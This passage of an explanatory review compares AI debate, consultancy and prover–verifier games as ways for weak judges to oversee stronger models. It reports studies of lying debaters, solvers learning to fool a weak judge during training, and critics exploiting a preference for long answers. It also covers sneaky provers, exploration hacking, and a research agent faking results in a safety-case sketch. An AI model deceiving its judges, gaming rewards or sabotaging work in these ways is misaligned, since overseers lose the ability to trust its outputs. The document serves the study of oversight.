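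With people arguing, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter. To encourage honest probabilities and short sessions, the researchers scored judges by

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the final probability given to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. The average was −0.89 in human debates but −1.24 in human consultancies, so the typical judge of a consultancy would have scored better by not listening.

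Consultancy did badly because dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. The most common problem in debates was an honest debater using the evidence poorly, which contributed to 46% of the mistakes. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to use evidence better and more skilled consultants to hide it better. But more skilled debaters would also be better at lying, and the dishonest debaters in this trial may have missed their strongest strategies.

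The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing: judges were 78% accurate in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 repeated its quotations, seldom engaged with its opponent, and lied so badly that judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). The difference between human debate and consultancy is only just significant ($p=0.04$), and the researchers added the consultancy condition months after data collection began. Judges also learned the right answer after each session so that they could improve, which makes them somewhat like a trained verifier.

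Khan, Hughes and colleagues had better results with language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Weaker models that judged the debates were right 76% of the time, against 48% when they answered without help. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive.

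None of these debaters had trained by playing against each other. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters this way in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, again with questions about hidden passages. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by about four percentage points, while training consultants to persuade did not raise it. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, the trained debaters also used more quotations. Quoting is a natural way to win when the judge can't see the text, but it is less useful if the judge has all the evidence and still can't work out the answer.

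### Judges who lack the skill

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, only the debaters saw an article containing the evidence. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the arguments, and four models of different strengths, including Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, acted as judges.

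Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks when the consultant had to argue for an assigned answer. Kenton and colleagues call this form of consultancy a weak baseline because half of the assigned answers were wrong. A harder test is to compare debate with the judge answering alone.

When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. All of them did better still when they simply read the article. On text questions where nothing was hidden, the results were mixed:

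| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better ($p=0.037$) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference ($p=0.1$) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges, since both are weaker than the debaters but probably strong enough to follow their arguments. They gained little or nothing from debate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' earlier training prepared them to answer questions but not to judge debates, and suggest fine-tuning them for it. Asking the judge to reason step by step before deciding didn't help, and sometimes made it less accurate.

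The study also let the arguing model choose its own side, as it might in real training. Judges tended to follow a consultant that had chosen its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. In debate, they were much better at rejecting wrong choices, but they also rejected more right ones. On questions without a hidden article, the two effects roughly cancelled out in overall accuracy. They may not cancel out in training, because a judge that rewards a model's mistakes will reinforce those mistakes.

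### When accuracy is the wrong measure

In 2025, Sudhir and colleagues objected that judge accuracy is the wrong way to assess consultancy. In the usual experiment, the researcher makes the consultant lie half the time. In training, a model learns to give whichever answer earns more reward, so the important question is whether telling the truth earns more than lying. They proposed measuring this with an agent score difference, which is the logarithm of the judge's belief in a truthful agent minus the logarithm of its belief in a lying one.

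For example, suppose a judge gives a truthful consultant's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying consultant's answer 0.6. The difference is

$$\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.6 \approx 0.29$$

This judge always sides with the consultant. If the consultant lies half the time, the judge is right half the time, which is no better than chance. The consultant still gets a higher reward by telling the truth.

In a debate, the judge's probabilities for the two answers add up to 1. A judge who always gave the truthful debater a probability of 4/7, or about 57%, would produce the same score difference of 0.29. Debate would then have an accuracy of 100%, compared with 50% for the other protocol, even though both reward honesty equally.

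Changing the measure doesn't always remove debate's advantage. In the human trial by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 74% of consultancy sessions, and lying consultants won 40% of the time. Assuming consultants were assigned to lie in half the sessions, truthful ones won about 88% of the time. If we use win rates in place of judges' beliefs, the difference between the natural logs of the truthful and lying sides' win rates is about 0.79 for consultancy and 1.66 for debate, where the truthful side won 84% of the time.

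The score difference also depends on how well the agent lies. If training raised the judge's belief in the lying consultant from 0.6 to 0.8, the difference would fall to zero. A score from untrained models therefore shows which way training will push at first, but that direction may change later.

### Critics for code and logic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) did not force any model to lie. One model proposes a solution and defends it. In debate, a second copy of the model acts as critic and can agree or disagree, while in consultancy there is no critic. The judge, a weaker model, sees the whole problem and decides whether the solution is correct. The problems were 976 programming contest questions and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out the rule behind some example grids and applies it to a new one.

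The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages one score for identifying correct solutions and another for identifying incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts every solution is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 41%. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, and recorded how often it had checked the solution for itself.

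| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
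| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones in the three pairs that gained, and about as good in the other two. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic knows more than the judge and the judge checks what the critic says.

The post *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes an example of each outcome. In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is $2n-1$, but the proposed program rejected only totals below $n$. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing input. The judge then independently checked that a three-node tree has a total of at least 5,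 so a total of 3 is impossible, and rejected the program.

In the other example, a program failed when $n$ was 0, and the critic correctly identified the failure. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for $n=0$ that the program did not contain. It confidently dismissed the objection, although the information it had was enough to show that the critic was right.

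Five pairs are too few to establish the general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. In each pair, the critic's advantage and the judge's habit of checking were either both present or both absent, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The pairs that gained were also the most capable. The size of the gain can also depend on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because the original prompt had encouraged scepticism and made the judge reject too many correct solutions in consultancy.

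When debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. This is encouraging for training, where accepting a wrong solution means rewarding it.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the pairs that gained, leaving out the rebuttals changed the verdict in at most 6% of cases. Kenton and colleagues had also found in 2024 that three rounds of debate were no better than one. Rebuttals are central to the theory of debate but have made little difference in these tests. However, the debaters had not been trained to use rebuttals, and training might make them more useful.

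### People who start with the wrong belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied judges who already had opinions, unlike the judges in the reading trials, who started with none about the stories. The researchers recruited 507 people and chose ten scientific and technological topics that few of them would know well, such as mirror life. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. Each person chose between two specific claims, saw Claude Opus 4.5 argue about them, and chose again.

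Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate ($p=0.028$). After a consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. These results favour debate less clearly than they appear to, partly because the people who saw debates happened to start with more wrong answers and so had more to correct. The groups were also small. Judging by the percentages, about 92 people saw debates and 80 saw consultancies. With so few people, it is hard to tell whether 57.6% is better than guessing, or whether the nine-point gap between the groups is more than chance.

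Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of several people. Votes weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Language models had mixed results as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the stronger models could already answer more than 80% of the questions, so they didn't represent an overseer who needs help. The researchers also gave some models false beliefs by writing them into the prompt. In this setting, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. But a model that sticks to a belief in its prompt may just be following instructions, which makes it a poor stand-in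 for a person with a mistaken opinion.

### Training against a weaker judge

In most of these trials, the models followed prompts and did not learn from the verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class through debate. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgment provides the reward.) One copy solved hard mathematics problems and another criticised the solutions. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that was not trained during the experiment. It voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

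Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Adding a critic kept the verdicts reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held up.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

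The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge and training with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the two-point gain less important than the stability. Without labels, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Some of the stability may have come from slower training. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the solver on only half of each batch. The solver therefore had less opportunity to learn to fool the judge in the same number of steps.

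The result also depended on limiting the length of the critic's objections. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they can also stop an honest critic from explaining a complicated error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts it.

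The solver learned to fool an even weaker judge sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this, a rare case in which a further round of debate helped. Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic with correct answers while keeping the judge fixed. The critic learned to persuade the judge, but slowly, and the researchers suggest that the judge may have been too erratic and too hard to sway.

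## Complements or rivals

Chen and colleagues argue that it would be better to avoid debate altogether. They say debate protects the verifier only if the two models have proper incentives to debate and the same computational abilities, and one of them is truthful. They doubt that these assumptions are realistic, and are most concerned about truthfulness. Their alternative is a proof in which a single prover answers the verifier's checks.

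The paper's verifier is a fixed algorithm, so its protocol isn't a trained prover–verifier game. Its guarantees cover only computations that are robust or that query an oracle with a special algebraic form. A trained prover–verifier game might share some of the weaknesses the paper attributes to debate.

### Two equally able models

Self-play is the usual answer to the worry about unequal ability, because two copies of one network are equally strong. But the copies can still have different information. Suppose one copy writes a program and decides, in its private notes, to mishandle lists with repeated values. The other copy sees only the program, so it has to search for a flaw its opponent already knows about. Letting the second copy read the first one's reasoning, as Irving suggests for prover–estimator debate, would help, but it might fail if training has taught the model to keep such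 plans out of its notes. Kirchner and colleagues raise a similar concern about training a model's reasoning to be legible.

Debaters don't always need equal computing power. In the doubly-efficient protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a critic that can redo each written step will find the error even against a much stronger opponent. Equal power matters more when the critic can't check the steps, as with obfuscated arguments.

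Prover–verifier games have a similar weakness, because a stronger model may fool a verifier that has learned to resist only one model's sneaky solutions. Kirchner and colleagues limit their definition of soundness to provers from one model family because those are the models whose answers people want to use.

### Honesty as a result of incentives

Defenders of debate can reply that they expect the game to produce an honest debater rather than assuming one. According to *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), a model in a debate has an incentive to tell the truth if it knows that its opponent can catch a lie and refute it convincingly.

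Chen and colleagues anticipate this reply, which they trace to Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They point out that the claim may not hold in a particular setting. Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between the theorems and training. In the theorems, the verifier's protection depends on one prover following the honest strategy. In training, the 2018 proposal doesn't assign that strategy to either debater and relies on the reward to teach it to both.

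Training on the reward may not make a model honest. An opponent can't catch a lie in an obfuscated argument, and a judge with a consistent blind spot may reject a correct objection. Training may also stop far from the equilibrium, as it did in Guan and Hou's experiment with small models. But when Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a solver against a weak judge, adding a critic kept the solver accurate for much longer. The incentives seem to work for some tasks and judges, so a developer would need evidence that they work for the task at hand.

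Bowman (2023), in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, defended the adversarial format against a different objection. An audience member suggested a format closer to peer review, where authors defend what they believe. Bowman answered that nobody can assume a language model argues for what it believes. He thought a criminal trial was a closer comparison, since everyone's motives in a trial are somewhat suspect.

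He also objected to relying on a single model. If a model writes an argument and a person only checks whether it looks right, the result depends heavily on human reasoning being reliable. Chen and colleagues' proposed verifier avoids part of this problem, because an algorithm chooses the checks and a few wrong answers can't change the conclusion. But Zhang and colleagues point out that formal work on both debate and single-prover proofs treats human judgments as correct by definition. The theorems therefore don't protect against a person who consistently judges wrongly.

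### Ways to combine them

Bowman's version of debate already has two safeguards. The judge should favour an answer only after seeing a fully satisfactory case for it, and otherwise stay at 50% confidence, even if one debater argued much better. The opponent should raise anything the judge might miss. Bowman called them somewhat redundant but wanted both. Even after months of practice, judges in the human trial confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions.

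The two methods could strengthen each other, because a prover–verifier game trains the overseer to reject unsound work and debate supplies an opponent. Hammond and Adam-Day treat the two as versions of one game and expect such methods to scale best if the verifier can learn the protocol.

The most direct way to combine the two methods would be to use a trained verifier as a debate judge. A developer would train it on labelled problems against sneaky provers, freeze it, and then have it judge debates about problems without known answers. In the closest attempt, Radhakrishnan trained a Claude 2 judge and debaters together at Anthropic. Bowman reported that the debaters gained about 100 Elo points, enough to beat an untrained debater about 64% of the time. The judge became more accurate even though the dishonest debaters had improved too. Both Radhakrishnan and Bowman wanted to know whether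 a judge's training carries over to new and much harder subjects, which Bowman called a big open question.

That judge had learned from debaters' arguments. The verifier in the 2024 game was trained on many subtly flawed solutions but no objections to solutions, so a critic that harshly criticizes correct solutions might easily mislead it. The verifier would probably need training on some labelled debates before it could serve as a judge.

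Kirchner and colleagues also suggest using the sneaky prover to train critics, but they didn't try it. The sneaky prover would write wrong solutions and the critic would learn to find the flaws. The critic could gain a point for objecting to a wrong solution and lose one for objecting to a correct one. If half the solutions are correct, a critic that objects to every solution averages zero. But the critic would earn the same point for an invented flaw as for a real one, because the label shows only that the answer is wrong. The trainer could ask the sneaky prover to record where it planted the error, and compare the critic's objection with that record. The critic could then start debating with some skill at finding planted errors, though it would have had no practice with errors the prover didn't know about.

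Debate could also provide labels where correct answers are hard or expensive to collect. Kirchner and colleagues expect their game to be less useful in those cases. They suggest that a verifier could then learn from how convincing an argument is, and cite the debate experiments by Khan and colleagues. One way to do this would be to hold a debate about each unlabelled solution and use the verdict as its label, but nobody seems to have tested this.

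If 7% of the debate verdicts on 10,000 solutions were wrong, the verifier would train on 700 false labels. Scattered mistakes would mostly add noise, but if most of the 700 involved units, the verifier would learn to accept faulty units. Using the verifier as the debate judge would make this worse, because it would then train on its own mistakes. A developer could pay experts to work through a random sample of the problems to at least estimate how often the verdicts were wrong.

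### The mind-changing game

Kirchner and colleagues describe another combination, a "mind-changing" game for yes-or-no questions. A single prover argues alternately for yes and for no, each time trying to shift the verifier's judgment as far as possible. They left this game to future work.

They liken it to Evan Hubinger's proposal in *AI safety via market making* (2020). In that proposal, one model, the predictor, estimates what a person will think about a question at the end of the procedure. Another, the adversary, writes an argument meant to move the person as far as possible from that estimate. The predictor then revises its estimate, and the two repeat this until the estimate stops changing. The developer keeps only the predictor.

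For the faulty program that should return the second-largest value in a list, the predictor might start with an 80% chance that a person will accept it. If the adversary then presents the list 5, 5, 3 and the estimate drops to 5%, the adversary earns 0.75, the size of the change. If no further argument moves the estimate much, the predictor's final output is that the person would reject the program. Hubinger compares the predictor to a market maker, whose price settles once no trader can profit by presenting another argument.

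For this to work, the adversary must care only about its next move. If it planned ahead, it could first argue the estimate up to 95% and then present the list, earning 0.15 and then 0.90. Hubinger sees this requirement as an advantage over debate because he expects it to be easier to check that a model isn't planning several steps ahead than that a debater's plans stop at the end of the current debate.

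Hubinger also argues that the predictor must account for every potentially convincing argument, whereas a debate covers only the debaters' two positions. A commenter replied that debate could cover far more, because a short transcript from good debaters can stand for an exponentially larger tree of arguments, while the predictor only predicts what a person would think after reading a short series of arguments. The commenter also warned that a person may stop changing their mind before reaching the correct answer.

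A verifier trained on labels would help with this last problem because it would learn to predict the correct answer rather than a person's final opinion. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language-model agents, but presents it as an alternative to debate.

### What debate has to establish

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, does one or two weeks' worth of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The paper focuses mainly on the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

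The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. This share stays small while the company uses the agent.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

A reward that has stopped rising isn't enough to establish the first claim. A debater might avoid a strong counterargument to keep training from reinforcing it, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. They suggest freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably hadn't been holding back. They have several similar ideas, but say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, which they call a major gap.

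For the second claim, the developer has no labels to check the answers against, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal process that follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end and asks for a human judgment on each. The developer must show that debate gives nearly the same results as this process, which requires a way to deal with obfuscated arguments. The developer must also show that the process is usually right.

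A debater could define a term one way in one subclaim and another way in the next, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim wouldn't notice. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover–estimator debate doesn't include it. In AI research, a good plan may also rest on intuitions about what is promising, which are hard to defend step by step. Buhl and colleagues expect that getting sufficiently accurate human judgments will be one of the hardest parts of their debate-based safety case.

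To support the third claim, the company would continue debate training while using the agent. It would subject every answer and action to a debate and retrain the models at regular intervals. It would use the final paper only if the paper also passed several separate debates.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose it takes at least 20, the agent takes 200 actions in a run, and 1% of its actions are bad. The average run has two bad actions, and if errors are independent, 20 in one run is extremely unlikely. But an average of 1% could mean that every action is bad in one run out of a hundred, so the error rate has to stay low within each run. Buhl and colleagues add that the argument fails if separate runs can coordinate.

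The debate sketch concludes that its safety case isn't strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying a system after its development, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism seems to apply less to the debate sketch than to some others, because the sketch's argument depends on how the developer trains the agent and limits its surroundings.

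### What a prover–verifier game would owe

Buhl and colleagues wrote their list for debate. The rough comparison below applies it to the 2024 prover–verifier game, based on inferences from the game's rules.

| What must hold | Debate | Prover–verifier game |
|---|---|---|
| Training has searched hard enough | Neither debater has avoided a winning argument | The sneaky prover hasn't avoided a convincing wrong solution |
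| Success goes with correctness | Debate matches the ideal process, and people judge well | The labels are right, and the verifier's skill carries over to unlabelled problems |
| Errors stay rare in use | New debates supply further training | New labels supply further training, or the verifier stays reliable without them |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | The same | The same |

Exploration hacking could affect both designs. If the sneaky prover withheld its most convincing wrong solutions, the verifier would look more robust than it was. Kirchner and colleagues tested their verifiers by training new attackers, and Buhl and colleagues suggest a similar test in which one debater continues training. Either test would be misleading if the model being trained held back.

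Researchers can measure the error rate of a prover–verifier game on labelled problems that the models haven't seen. They can do the same for debate in a subject like mathematics, by comparing human judgments with known answers. In both cases, the measurement may not apply to problems that nobody can check.

The designs differ most once the system is in use. Debate training needs only the judge's verdict, so the company can continue it on every new research question, whereas prover–verifier training needs labels, which new questions don't have. If the company trained the prover on the verifier's score alone, it would repeat the experiment that Kirchner and colleagues call iterative Goodharting, in which provers eventually learned to fool the verifier with wrong answers.

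### Conditions that favour each

A prover–verifier game has the advantage where correct answers are easy to obtain and the labelled problems resemble the ones that matter, because training can then correct the verifier. Debate is more attractive where labels are unavailable and people can judge the disputed points reliably. Both designs need answers that a model can justify in words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people find easy to do but hard to explain.

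Debate also benefits from questions that split into parts a person can judge separately. The gain depends on how much easier the parts are, because a person must divide a fixed amount of effort between them and can make a mistake on each. In Zhang and colleagues' example of checking a matrix product, five small random checks met the targets for both kinds of error, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same effort did not. The example assumes how demanding each task is for a person. Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

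The verifier in a prover–verifier game reads the whole solution, so nobody has to split it up, but the solution has to be simple enough for a weak model to follow. Bowman's version of debate has a similar limit. He said it doesn't work if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. The 2018 debate proposal was meant to handle such questions by following one path through the argument.

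The two designs use human time differently. Kirchner and colleagues needed people only to test the results, though in other subjects experts might have to produce the labels. Debate needs people to judge, or a model that imitates their judgments. Bowman reports that the student debaters in the human trial came in for several hours a week for several months. A model could replace most of this work, but Buhl and colleagues would then require evidence that it judges as people do and doesn't deliberately misrepresent them.

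Neither design needs two separately trained strong models, because one network can play both debaters or both prover roles. During training, a debate usually requires the strong model to argue both sides of each question, while a prover–verifier game requires it to write one solution at a time, which a much smaller model reads. After training, the strong model can answer alone in either design. But under the safety case sketch, the company would have to keep running an opponent, because every answer and action would still lead to a debate.
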